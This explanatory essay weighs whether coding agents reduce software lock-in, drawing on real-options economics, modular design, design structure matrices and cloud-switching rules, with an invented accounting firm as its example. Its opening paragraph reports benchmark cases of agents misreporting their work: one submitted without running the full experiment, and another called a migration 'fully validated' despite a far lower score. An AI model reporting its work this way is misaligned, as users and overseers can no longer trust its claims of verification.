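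Cai and colleagues found that the agents were much better at writing code than at checking it. On one project, GPT-5.6-sol submitted its work without running the full experiment, which it estimated would take a few hours. Another model, Muse Spark 1.3, called a migration "fully validated" although its score was far below the published one. Unlike the others, Opus 5 ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published number before it finished. This made it both the most successful agent and the most expensive, so the cost of a migration done by AI should include the cost of checking it.

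Checking is harder when nobody has written down what the software should do. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CodeMeepo* that the old source code is often the only specification. Their system therefore checks each stage of a migration with an outside test that the agents neither write nor change. The accounting firm is unlikely to have such a test for an app that an agent built in an hour. It could create a partial substitute by running the old app and recording its responses, as Hong and colleagues did to produce their checks. The app is also far smaller than Bun, so an agent has a fair chance of rewriting it well.

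However, a recording only covers the cases somebody thought to try. In another of Hong and colleagues' tasks, agents replaced the framework of a server that accepts uploaded files. The old and new versions behaved the same unless a request had an extra space in one of its headers, in which case they passed the upload to different parts of the program. The benchmark's designers had not known about this difference. If a client's accounting software sent that extra space, the firm might not find out about the problem until the client complained.

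### Data, outside parties and people

An agent can also do much of the work of moving the firm's data. It can write a program that exports the invoices, turns each free-form document into rows in linked tables and compares the totals afterwards. Records that don't fit the new tables are harder to move. For example, if the app only began asking for a client number in March, several hundred earlier invoices might not have one. The agent can list them within minutes, but somebody at the firm may have to work out whose they are. Clients also keep uploading while the copy is running, so someone has to decide when to switch over and what to do if the totals disagree.

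The benchmarks provide little evidence about any of this. Hong and colleagues tested four kinds of migration, but moving a live database was not one of them, and the projects in XStack are experiments that agents can run again from the beginning. Google's migration of identifiers is more relevant. Three developers migrated 39 of them in twelve months with help from a language model. Ziftci and colleagues report that the model generated 74% of the code changes, about half of which people then edited further, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as before.

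That saving did not extend to every stage. Two of the 39 identifiers accounted for about half of all the editing, and because they affected several teams, developers had to release those changes slowly and watch for problems, which the tool did not help with. The model was an older version of Gemini, so a current one would probably do more of the editing, but it would not necessarily shorten a deliberately slow release.

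Nikolov and colleagues give a higher estimate for a different migration at Google, between two date and time libraries. Engineers estimated that the tool cut the time needed to change small groups of connected files by about 89%. For large groups, they still had to plan the order of the changes and coordinate with reviewers. Both savings are engineers' estimates rather than timed comparisons, but they suggest that AI helps most when a change stays within a few files.

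Connections to other companies involve work that the firm's agent can't do. The agent can rewrite the firm's side of the nightly export, or build a layer that keeps delivering invoices in the old format. It can't change the bookkeeping vendor's program or a script that a client's employee wrote two years ago. If the firm has to drop the old format, it must tell the vendor and the client, wait for them to adapt and perhaps run both versions in the meantime. AI may well reduce their work too, if they use it, but the firm still has to wait for them.

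Agents can shorten the changeover a great deal, as Bun's 11 days show, but it is less clear how much they reduce retraining. Sumner wanted the team to be able to maintain the new code, so the agents kept it close to the Zig original and left most of the tidying for later. As a result, about 4% of the code is still in blocks marked as unsafe, where Rust's usual guarantees about memory don't apply. devtake asks whether people will be able to maintain such code over the next five years, and nobody can know that yet. The accounting firm has less to relearn, because its staff see the approval screen but not the database.

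### What vendors may still charge

Even if AI makes code cheaper to write, it doesn't shorten a customer's contract with a vendor. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider in a year. Some of the others are presumably satisfied, but the CMA concluded that barriers to switching tie customers to their first choice even as their needs change. The barriers it named include egress fees, differences between vendors' features and interfaces, and staff skills that don't carry over. Many customers also commit to spending a certain amount with a vendor. The CMA decided that these agreements don't harm competition in their current form, because rival vendors can profitably compete against them, but a customer partway through one may still find it expensive to leave.

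Those findings date from July 2025, before the large AI-run ports. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, "at least to a degree". Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to remove egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. The CMA adds that it remains to be seen how much these steps will help.

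The European Union has gone further by law. Its Data Act currently limits what a cloud provider can charge a departing customer to the direct costs of the switch, as the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* explains. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that from 12 January 2027 providers can't charge for the switch itself, including the transfer of data to a new provider or to the customer's own servers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that a provider can't demand more than two months' notice, whatever minimum period the contract sets. Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* says these rules apply to providers of every size, although a pending EU reform called the Digital Omnibus may change that.

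A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early if it disclosed the penalty beforehand. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the penalty must be proportionate and gives the example of a customer who leaves six months into a one-year contract. Providers can also charge for data transfers when a customer uses two clouds in parallel, which could affect a cautious firm that keeps its old store running beside the new one for a few months. The details are still being settled. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator was taking comments on its draft guidance until November 2026. Whatever the final wording, the customer still pays for its own migration work.

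### The firm's bill after the savings

The table illustrates the possible savings with an invented budget, in which agents first cut the cost of code from $45,000 to $5,000 and then also halve the cost of moving the data.

| Invented figures, in thousands of dollars | Without agents | Agents rewrite the code | Agents also halve the data cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Stored data | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
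| Client integrations | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Downtime and retraining | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 22.5 |

Cutting the cost of the code from $45,000 to $5,000 saves 89%, which matches the estimate by Google's engineers for small groups of files. That saving is reasonable for a small app with good tests but optimistic for one without them. If the agents saved only half the cost of the code, the total would be $47,500. Even if the code cost nothing, the firm would still pay $25,000 unless the data also became cheaper to move.

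The drop from 70 to 22.5 is large enough that the partners might replace a document store they would otherwise have put up with for years. The objection that early choices no longer bind is therefore largely right about choices where nearly all the cost of switching is in rewriting code, such as a programming language or a web framework, provided that good tests exist. It is much weaker for the database, the login system and any interface that other companies use. Data and client integrations make up 64% of the total in the last column, compared with 31% in the first. Whether avoiding a $22,500 bill justifies a more flexible design at the start depends on how likely the firm is to switch.

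## What it is worth to keep a choice open

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a decision later, when more is known. The accounting firm would have one if its agent built the invoice app so that the firm could cheaply replace the vendor's document store with a relational database. The partners would switch if they came to need reports across clients, and otherwise leave the app alone. In *The Business Value of Options in Software Products, Projects, and Processes*, the computer scientist Kevin Sullivan values such an option at what its holder can expect to gain from it, minus what it cost to obtain.

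A real option has value when the future is uncertain, the investor can't get all the money back, and the decision can wait. The CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, citing the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, finds that most investments meet these conditions to some degree. If the partners knew today that they would never want the reports, the ability to switch would be worthless. If switching cost nothing, they could pick any database now and change it later. And if they had to make a permanent choice today, they couldn't use anything they learned next year.

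### A forest and a factory

The case for holding back from an irreversible step comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, added the value of learning more to the usual comparison of costs and benefits. People who develop a wild area lose the chance to act on what they later learn about it.

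The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The value of the crops is certain, but the value of the forest depends on whether it contains useful genetic material. Suppose the owner waits one period and finds out. Clearing the forest then brings 140 in total, while keeping it brings 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't. An owner who waits therefore ends up with 320 or 140, while one who decides today to preserve the forest forever ends up with 320 or 60. Arrow and Fisher called the gain from such learning quasi-option value. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk can gain this way, but the OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that information is worth having only if the owner is still free to act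 on it.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a company deciding when to build a factory. The factory costs $800 to build, costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains an average of $386 in today's money. The company gives up the first sale but avoids owning a factory that earns only $50 a year. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sale would outweigh that protection and the company should build now.

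Fisher argued that this $86 and quasi-option value are the same thing. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains why they differ. In the factory example, the company's plan would be worth only $273 if it put off building for a year but learned nothing about the price. Learning the price first raises that to $386, so the quasi-option value is roughly $113. Subtracting the $27 that the delay itself costs leaves the $86. An agent that postpones a choice always loses something like the $27, but it gains something like the $113 only if someone finds out more in the meantime.

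### How far benefits should exceed costs

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought this reasoning to a wide audience. An investor who commits gives up the chance to wait for more information, and the book counts that loss as part of the cost of investing. A project that barely covers its direct cost is therefore not worth starting yet.

How much more than its cost it should be worth is the subject of McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that defers the canal can still build it later, but one that builds it can't restore the ecology, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin. In Pindyck's notation, the investor should go ahead once the project's value V reaches a threshold V*:

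V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

Here V is what the finished project would be worth today, and I is the cost of building it, which the investor can't recover. The risk-free interest rate is r, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of V, such as the income a finished project would already be earning. The volatility σ measures how widely V swings from year to year, in percentage terms. β is a number above 1 calculated from r, δ and σ. The formula assumes that V changes by random percentages and that the chance to invest never expires.

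Pindyck's basic case sets r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%. That makes β equal to 2, so the project should be worth twice its cost before anyone builds it. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also find a factor of two under reasonable assumptions. If σ rises to 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost, because greater uncertainty makes waiting more useful. If instead δ doubles to 8%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost, because waiting costs more.

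### The accounting firm's choice in numbers

Nobody could estimate σ for an invoice app, but the firm can compare its choices with simpler arithmetic. The figures here are invented and in thousands of dollars. An app built directly on the vendor's store is worth 100 to the firm if its needs stay simple. With probability 0.3, the partners later need cross-client reports, and the app is then worth 90 minus the switching cost, S. A flexible design that keeps the store replaceable costs 8 more but lets the firm switch later at no further cost. It is worth 92 if needs stay simple and 82 if the partners need the reports.

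If S is 70, the bill for a switch without help from agents, the expected values are:

Committing to the store: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (90 − 70) = 76

Flexible design: 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 82 = 89

Committing is still better in seven cases out of ten, but only by 8. In the other three it is worse by 62.

For a switching cost of S, committing is worth 97 − 0.3 × S and the flexible design is worth 89, so the flexible design is worth more when S is above about 26.7. In the table, the firm's switching cost falls to 30 when agents rewrite the code and to 22.5 when they also halve the cost of moving the data.

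| Switching cost S | Value of committing | Value of flexible design | Flexibility pays if the chance of needing the reports is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 76 | 89 | 11% |
| 30 | 88 | 89 | 27% |
| 22.5 | 90.25 | 89 | 36% |

As rewriting gets cheaper, the clear advantage of staying flexible shrinks to almost nothing, and then the less flexible option becomes the better one. So programmers who say that agents have reduced lock-in are right about this firm, if it can expect the full saving.

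The example overstates the value of the flexible design by assuming that a later switch is free, which few designs allow. If the firm still had to pay 5, flexibility would save it only 25 of the 30, and 0.3 × 25 is less than 8. The firm also doesn't have to switch. If it could manage without the reports and still get 50 out of the app, it would do that rather than pay 70 and be left with 20. Committing would then be worth 85, and the flexible design would be ahead by 4 instead of 13.

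*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026), a theoretical paper without data, derives a similar rule for startups. A startup that builds a product quickly and cheaply has to rework the code only if the product succeeds, because it discards the code if the product fails. In the simplest version of the rule, building quickly is better when the cost of the rework, multiplied by the chance of success, is less than the extra cost of building robustly. The firm should likewise treat its 0.3 as the chance that it both still uses the app and wants the reports.

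They then correct that simple version, because parts of a robust build may be reusable after the original plan fails. The accounting firm might reuse its replaceable storage code in a second app. If that reuse were worth 2 whenever needs stayed simple, the break-even would fall from 26.7 to 22, and the flexible design would be just worthwhile even at 22.5.

### Putting the choice off

The firm could also wait to choose a database. Suppose the partners will soon decide on the merger, which will settle whether they need the reports. The agent can then build directly on whichever database fits, without spending 8 on flexibility or S on a switch. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97, minus the cost of waiting. Waiting beats the flexible design if it costs less than 8. If S is only 22.5, committing now is better than the flexible design, so waiting is the best option only if it costs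 less than 6.75.

If handling invoices by email in the meantime costs $1,000 a month, the firm can afford to wait almost eight months for the merger decision when S is 30 or 70. If there is only an even chance of a decision by then, waiting is worth half as much, and the firm should wait no more than four months. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

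An agent can often start building the app before choosing its database. It could build the upload page and the approval screen using a few sample invoices in a plain file, let the partners try them, and choose the database just before real clients start uploading. Claude Code did something similar when it chose PostgreSQL but put off choosing a hosting company.

Keeping choices open is part of lean software development, which Mary and Tom Poppendieck adapted from manufacturing. Lean Essays (2003) describes developers starting with only part of the requirements and working in short rounds so that feedback can shape the design. They delay commitments until the "last responsible moment", which the Poppendiecks define as "the moment at which failing to make a decision eliminates an important alternative" (quoted in Wirfs-Brock, 2011, *Agile Architecture Myths #2*). The programming magazine Dr.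 Dobb's credits the term to the Lean Construction Institute and warns that after this moment, decisions get made by default.

That moment is easier to define than to find. Breur's *Why decide later?* (2014) argues that the cost of delay doesn't jump at any one point, and that people may recognise the last responsible moment only after it has passed. In the invoice app, the first upload by a real client is a fairly visible marker, but the cost of switching keeps growing long after that. Wirfs-Brock counts the slogan among the myths of agile architecture. According to Agile Pain Relief's *Last Responsible Moment*, she would rather have teams decide at the "most responsible moment", when they know enough to choose well, than wait nervously until they are about to lose an alternative. Her advice fits the firm's figures better, because once the merger is settled, further waiting costs $1,000 a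 month and teaches the firm nothing.

### What does not carry over from finance

Sullivan's *Software Design* was an early proposal that engineers use the theory of financial options to treat design as irreversible investment in assets of uncertain value. Other researchers later applied option-pricing formulas to IT projects. Amram (2004) rejected this approach in *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation*, and the formulas do depend on conditions that software rarely meets.

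The standard method prices an option by combining it with a traded asset whose price moves in step with the project, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. But no traded asset rises in price when, for example, a small accounting firm starts wanting cross-client reports. Heinrich, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Well-Founded Valuation of Managerial Flexibilities in IT Investment Projects*, conclude that a perfect hedge of this kind is unrealistic for IT projects because their risks are mostly unique to them.

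The firm has no price history either, so it can't estimate volatility. Even an estimate might mislead, because the usual formulas let a project's value grow without limit, while software ages and can save a firm only a limited amount of money. Heinrich and colleagues warn that this can overstate an option's value, and by more the longer the option lasts. The firm's option also has no expiry date. Instead, switching gets more expensive over time. McDonald and Siegel's model can handle an opportunity that disappears at an unknown time, but someone still has to supply the probability that it will disappear.

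To get around the missing market, Pindyck suggests calculating the expected value of each strategy and picking the highest, as the firm did above. The drawback is that no theory then determines the right discount rate, but this hardly matters for a switch a year or so away. Discounting the 70 by 10% reduces it to about 64, and 0.3 × 64 is about 19, still far above 8.

Heinrich and colleagues want more accurate models, partly because managers distrust the existing ones and rarely use them. For an agent deciding which of its choices deserve attention, a much rougher estimate is enough, because the agent only needs to know which side of the inequality a choice falls on. With S at 70, any chance above 11% favours flexibility, so the decision is the same whether the partners would say 20% or 40%. With S at 30, a small error can change the decision, but the mistake costs little. If the true chance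 were 20%, the flexible design would lose the firm only 2.

McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, found the same tolerance in the investment model. He compared the best possible timing with crude rules, such as investing once a project is worth one and a half times its cost. The crude rules generally captured at least half of the option's value and often as much as 90%. In one case the best threshold was 1.63 times the cost, and any threshold from 1.35 to 2.12 preserved at least 90% of the value. This suggests that someone who accepts the model's reasoning can use a rough threshold, but McDonald tested the rules inside the model, so the result doesn't show that the model suits software. The agent also still needs a guess about the firm's future, and the partners can probably make a better one than it can, which is part of the value of asking them.

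### Building for needs that never come

An agent that applies this advice too broadly might make everything replaceable, which would leave the firm worse off. Suppose the app involves ten choices, and keeping each one open costs 8. The database has a switching cost of 70 and a 30% chance of needing to change, so flexibility saves an expected 21. The other nine each have a switching cost of 5 and a 10% chance of needing to change, so flexibility saves an expected 0.5 on each. Keeping all ten open costs 80 to save an expected 25.5, a net loss of 54.5, while keeping only the database open yields an expected net gain of 13.

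Programmers have a slogan against such over-building, "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI. In Fowler's account, as InfoQ summarises it, a team that builds a feature too early wastes the work if it guessed wrong. Even if it guessed right, it has delayed something else that could have been earning money, and the extra code complicates every other change until the feature is needed. XP123's *Speculative Generality* describes simple design as the opposite bet, which saves the time and money that wrong guesses would have used up.

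Agents weaken part of this objection, because they make the flexible design cheaper to write too. If its extra cost fell from 8 to 4, flexibility would be worth paying for at any switching cost above 13.3, and the firm's lowest bill is 22.5. Beck's *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, most of which a model wrote for other models to read, argues that the real cost comes from speculative structure, which a team builds before the feature that needs it, rather than from typing. That cost doesn't fall when code gets easier to write. Such structure can even close off options. If the agent writes a storage layer for three imagined databases, later code has to fit that layer, even when it serves a need nobody imagined.

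Iasa Global, an association of software architects, accepts that flexibility brings complexity, defects and harder maintenance, but warns that slogans like YAGNI mislead people who ignore context. Fowler's costs of building, delay and carrying are compatible with the firm's inequality because they are part of the 8. YAGNI is right about the nine small choices, where the expected saving is a sixteenth of the cost. The database is different because of the 70. The way the design divides the software into modules largely determines how small the 8 can get.

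### An option that nobody knows about

All these sums depend on whoever runs the app in a year's time knowing that the store is replaceable. Suppose the agent builds the flexible design and doesn't mention it. If the partners later want the reports, they hire a developer who doesn't know about the replaceable layer and quotes the full 70 for a rewrite. If they accept, the app is worth 82 − 70 = 12 to them. The expected value of the flexible design is then 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 12 = 68, which is 8 less than if the agent had committed to the vendor's store, because the firm has paid for an option it never uses.

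The expected value is 68 plus 21 times the chance that the right person will know. This exceeds the 76 from committing only if that chance is above about 38%. With S at 30, there is less to gain, so the chance must be above 89%. Similarly, a forest owner who preserves the forest but never checks what it contains gets 320 or 60, the same as an owner who gave up the right to clear it. Traeger calls the gap between deciding in this now-or-never way and anticipating both the later choice and the news "the full value of sophistication". A user who never hears of the option can't get that value.

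The firm can also lose the option before it needs it, because someone doesn't know why the storage layer exists. A developer or a second agent may write the nightly export to read the vendor's store directly because that takes less code. After a few such changes, the firm can no longer replace the store, although it paid to be able to. A note like the ones Claude Code left with its handwritten caches could prevent this and would take little effort to write. It would have to reach the partners as well as the next developer, because the partners will decide whether the reports are worth a switch, and they will decide differently if they believe the switch costs 70.

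## How modular design keeps a choice replaceable

In the accounting firm example, the flexible design cost 8 to build and made a later switch free. How close a real app can come to that depends on how the agent divides it into modules, the parts that people can write and change separately. Having many modules isn't enough, because if the upload page, the approval screen and the nightly export each rely on how the vendor's store keeps its records, replacing the store means changing all three.

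In his classic 1972 paper, *On the Criteria to be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and to hide each one inside its own module. Other modules may use that module only through an interface, a fixed set of operations, and may not rely on how it carries them out. Programmers call this information hiding.

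Parnas's example was a program that builds a key word in context (KWIC) index. For each line of text, such as a book title, the program makes one version starting at each word, then sorts all the versions alphabetically so that a reader can find a title by any word in it. Parnas compared two ways of dividing this program into modules. Cai and Sullivan (2004) later reconstructed both in detail in *Software Design Spaces*. The first design follows the steps of the work, with modules for input, shifting the words, alphabetizing and output, and a fifth that runs the others. These modules share their data structures, so they depend on details such as the packing of four characters into each word of memory. The second design adds a module called Line Storage, which the others call to get lines, so they don't depend on how the lines are stored.

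The difference between the two designs matters when the text no longer fits in the computer's memory and has to be stored on disk. In Cai and Sullivan's analysis of the first design, how the program stores its input is tied to the code of four of the five modules, while in the second design it is tied only to the code of Line Storage.

### A matrix for the invoice app

A design structure matrix makes such ties visible. It lists the parts of a system, or the decisions behind them, along both sides of a square table, and a mark in a row shows what that part depends on. Suppose the agent wrote the invoice app so that three parts use the vendor's store directly, while the reminder emails reuse the approval screen's list of pending invoices:

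| Depends on: | Store | Upload | Approval | Export | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | · | | | | |
| Upload page | x | · | | | |
| Approval screen | x | | · | | |
| Nightly export | x | | | · | |
| Reminder emails | | | x | | · |

The marks in the first column are the parts that someone replacing the store would have to change. Now suppose the agent had put a storage interface in between, with operations such as "save this invoice" and "list the approved invoices":

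| Depends on: | Interface | Store | Upload | Approval | Export | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage interface | · | | | | | |
| Document store | x | · | | | | |
| Upload page | x | | · | | | |
| Approval screen | x | | | · | | |
| Nightly export | x | | | | · | |
| Reminder emails | | | | x | | · |

The store's column is now empty apart from its own dot. The store has become a hidden module, which other parts use only through a fixed interface, so a developer can replace it without changing those parts. The interface has become a design rule, a decision that many parts must follow. The marks have moved into the interface's column, and changing the interface would now be as disruptive as changing the store used to be. The agent has therefore replaced one commitment with another, which is worthwhile only if the firm is more likely to want a different store than different operations.

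An agent could draw such a matrix in seconds, but it should work from the code, not from its memory of what it wrote. Cai and Sullivan had earlier drawn matrices of the KWIC designs by hand. When they derived the matrices again from explicit rules about which choices are compatible, they found dependences they had missed, including one between the output code and the way the program stored the shifted lines. This exact method was slow. Their prototype took about a day to analyse a design with 20 variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. For an invoice app, an agent could find most of the dependences by searching the code for every use of the vendor's library.

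### What a replaceable module is worth

The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark brought modules and real options together in their book *Design Rules* (2000). They describe six operators, or basic moves, that turn an interconnected design into a modular one and let it develop further. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, define them as follows:

- Splitting divides a design into independent modules.
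- Substitution replaces one module with another.
- Augmenting adds a module or a new layer of them.
- Excluding leaves modules out of a minimal first version that can grow later.
- Inversion takes a feature that several modules have in common and turns it into a shared design rule.
- Porting makes a module work in other systems as well.

Splitting has to come before the last four because they only work on a modular system. To split a system, the designer must find out which parts depend on which, then write the design rules that keep the new modules compatible. Those rules usually take more work as the number of modules grows, so splitting a small app into as many pieces as possible makes no sense. In the invoice app, the agent splits the store from the screens when it introduces the storage interface.

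Substitution is possible without splitting, but then the owner can only replace the whole system. With separate modules, the firm could try several new stores, keep the best one and leave the approval screen alone. If all the candidates turned out worse than the existing store, it would simply keep what it had. This makes substitution a real option, and Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, explain what its value depends on. The result is the module's net option value (NOV):

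NOV = maximum over k of [ σ × √n × Q(k) − C × k − Z ]

Here k is the number of replacements the firm tries, and C is the cost of each attempt. The size of the module is n, and σ is its technical potential, which works like volatility in financial option pricing. σ√n measures how widely the value of an attempt may differ from that of the existing module. Q(k) is the expected result of the best of k attempts, as a multiple of σ√n. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, call it both an order statistic and a real option function. Q(1) is about 0.40 rather than zero because a failed attempt costs the firm only C. Each further attempt raises Q by less than the one before. Z is the cost of changing every part that depends on the module.

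The following invented case, in thousands of dollars, sets σ√n at 10 and C at 2:

| Attempts (k) | Q(k) | 10 × Q(k) − 2 × k | Net value if Z = 0.5 | Net value if Z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.8 | 2.3 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 2.9 | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −3.5 |

If the storage layer sits behind a good interface and Z is only 0.5, the firm does best by trying three replacements, for an expected gain of 2.4. If other parts use the storage layer directly and Z is 6, the expected gain is negative however many replacements the firm tries, so it will never replace the storage layer, even though the candidates are just as good. The same is true for any Z above 2.9.

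Coding agents change the calculation by making attempts cheaper. If an agent halves C to 1, four attempts have a net value of 0.5 even with Z at 6. The agent may also lower Z, but only for parts the firm controls.

Clark and Baldwin value a whole design by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. If the store is the only module worth replacing, the firm ends up 1.4 better off with an interface that costs 1, but worse off with one that costs 4.

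In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan point out that Baldwin and Clark's formula leaves indirect ripple effects out of the cost of switching a module. In the first matrix, Z would cover the upload page, the approval screen and the export, which use the store directly. It would leave out the reminder emails, which have no mark in the store's column, but they may also stop working if the approval screen's list changes along with the store.

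In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) tried the theory on the KWIC program. They represented Parnas's designs as matrices, valued them with real-options techniques and found results consistent with his conclusions. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the program is a textbook example and the researchers knew in advance which design Parnas considered better. In *A Formal Model for Automated Software Modularity and Evolvability Analysis*, Cai and Sullivan (2012) still wrote that the economic value of modularity was not adequately understood and that the field lacked a clear definition of when one design decision depends on another.

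For a small firm's app, σ is as hard to estimate here as the volatility in the investment formula. Z is easier to estimate because the agent can list the parts that use a component and judge how much work each would take to change. The agent's design also affects Z more than any other term.

### Coupling in real programs

Researchers have measured how far changes can spread in much larger programs, usually by calculating propagation cost, the average share of a system that a change to one part can affect, directly or through other parts. In the invoice app without the interface, a change to the store can affect all five parts, a change to the approval screen can affect two, and a change to any of the other three affects only that part. The propagation cost is therefore 10 effects out of a possible 25, or 40%.

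With the interface, the propagation cost is 12 out of 36, or 33%. The improvement looks small because a change to the interface can still affect everything. But replacing the store now affects one part instead of five. Propagation cost treats every part as equally likely to change, so it understates the benefit of a design that limits the effects of the one change the firm expects.

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin, 2006) uses design structure matrices to compare the Linux operating system, which volunteers and companies developed as open source, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then deliberately redesigned it to be more modular, and its propagation cost fell below that of a comparable version of Linux.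 A tightly coupled program can therefore be made more modular later, but its owner has to pay for the redesign, and a small firm would face that bill at about the time it wanted to switch.

An estimate of how far a change could spread can be much too low if it counts only direct dependences. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) reports that a change to a randomly chosen Firefox file could directly affect 10 other files on average and indirectly affect more than 2,300. Most changes surely spread much less far. Direct dependences decreased over time, but the share of files that a change could reach directly or indirectly stayed about the same. Developers who looked only at direct dependences would therefore have thought the program was becoming easier to change.

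In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) studied whether coupling stops people from replacing parts of a system. They followed the source files of one commercial product through six major releases over 15 years. Tightly coupled files were "harder to kill", meaning they were more likely to survive into the next version. The files that developers added in each release were also significantly more modular than the existing ones.

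The formula predicts this when Z is high, but a file that hundreds of others use may instead survive because it does something the program will always need, and nobody wants to replace it. The study also covers one successful product, and an unsuccessful one might have shown a different pattern.

MacCormack and colleagues counted a dependence when code in one source file called a function in another. If the bookkeeping program reads invoices directly from the vendor's store, it calls no function in the invoice app, so their measure would miss this dependence. Yet it is probably the hardest dependence to change, because another company owns the bookkeeping program.

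### The swap interfaces that agents write

A swap interface is a small layer around a component that lets another component replace it. Coding agents already write many of them. In Amplifying's July 2026 data, Fable 5 named a particular vendor as the upgrade path for 53 of the 163 features it built itself, either in the code or in its summary for the user. It named Redis for 16 caches, and Celery or BullMQ, two established tools for background jobs, for five of the six job queues. It named Sentry, a commercial error tracker, for 11 of the 25 custom systems for logging errors and monitoring the app.

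The best of these notes also state when to switch. One cache, for example, should be replaced with Redis once the app runs as several processes, because each process would otherwise keep its own copy of the results. A developer who reads that note a year later knows what to switch to and when, but they have to open the right file to find it. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, proposes a more dependable arrangement. It supplements information hiding with a "module guide", a structured document where designers and maintainers can easily find the parts of the software that concern them. An agent could collect its replacement notes in such a guide.

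Amplifying counted the notes but did not make any of the swaps, so its data can't show whether the interfaces work. The examples it printed suggest some would work much better than others.

Error tracking looks easiest to replace. Fable 5 wrote that a single function call would send the app's errors to Sentry, without changes to the places in the code that report them. That is plausible, since the app sends errors out but never needs to read them back.

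The cache is slightly harder to replace. Its interface has functions to get, set and delete entries, delete all entries whose names start with a given prefix, and clear the whole cache. A cache in the app's own memory can hold any object the program uses and is always available, but the Redis version has to convert objects into text or bytes and handle cases where the Redis server doesn't respond. Redis also has no single command for deleting entries by prefix. A developer can handle all of this inside the cache module, and no old data is worth moving, so the swap would probably be quick.

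Fable 5's biggest promise in the note was that a developer could switch from its handwritten logins to Supabase by replacing a single file. That may be true of the code, but the existing login data is in each user's browser, so clients might have to register again. Somebody would also have to write the access rules that the handwritten version couldn't enforce, and each of these steps could take more work than replacing the file.

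#### Code that only looks modular

An interface can also leave code dependent on a vendor in a way that is hard to see. Suppose the agent gives the firm's storage interface an operation called "find invoices", and the approval screen passes it a search filter written in the vendor's own format. The project looks modular, with a storage folder, a tidy interface and a note about replacing the store, and the approval screen never mentions the vendor by name. But the screen's code still depends on the vendor's query format, so the matrix should have a mark in the store's column. This is surface modularity, in which separate files still depend on the same decision. It is worse for the firm than having no interface, because the partners pay for the extra layer and may later rely on an option that they don't have.

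A reviewer reading the code may miss this, but an agent can test for it. It could write a second, crude version of the store that keeps invoices in a plain file, then run the app's tests with each version. If the approval screen works with the vendor's store and fails with the plain file, the error will show where the leak is. A replacement note is also much more credible if the agent has already replaced the component once. The crude version takes little work to write, and the firm may already have one if the agent used a plain file to postpone the choice of database.

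### What an interface cannot hide

Passing that test with a few sample invoices doesn't guarantee that a real switch will go smoothly, because some properties of a store affect the rest of the app through any interface. Cai and Sullivan were surprised to find such a link even in Parnas's second design, where the size of the input connects two data structures that were supposed to be independent. If the text grows until Line Storage has to move it to disk, the shifting module may no longer have room for a full copy of every shifted line and have to keep an index instead. They considered the dependence arguably spurious in their formal model, since a storage choice doesn't cause the input to grow, but noted that some changes would still require changing both modules together.

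Replacing a data store can affect code on the other side of the interface if the meaning of the data changes. Suppose the new store requires a client number on every invoice and the old one didn't. The interface still has the same operations, but "save this invoice" can now fail where it never failed before, so the upload page needs a message for the client.

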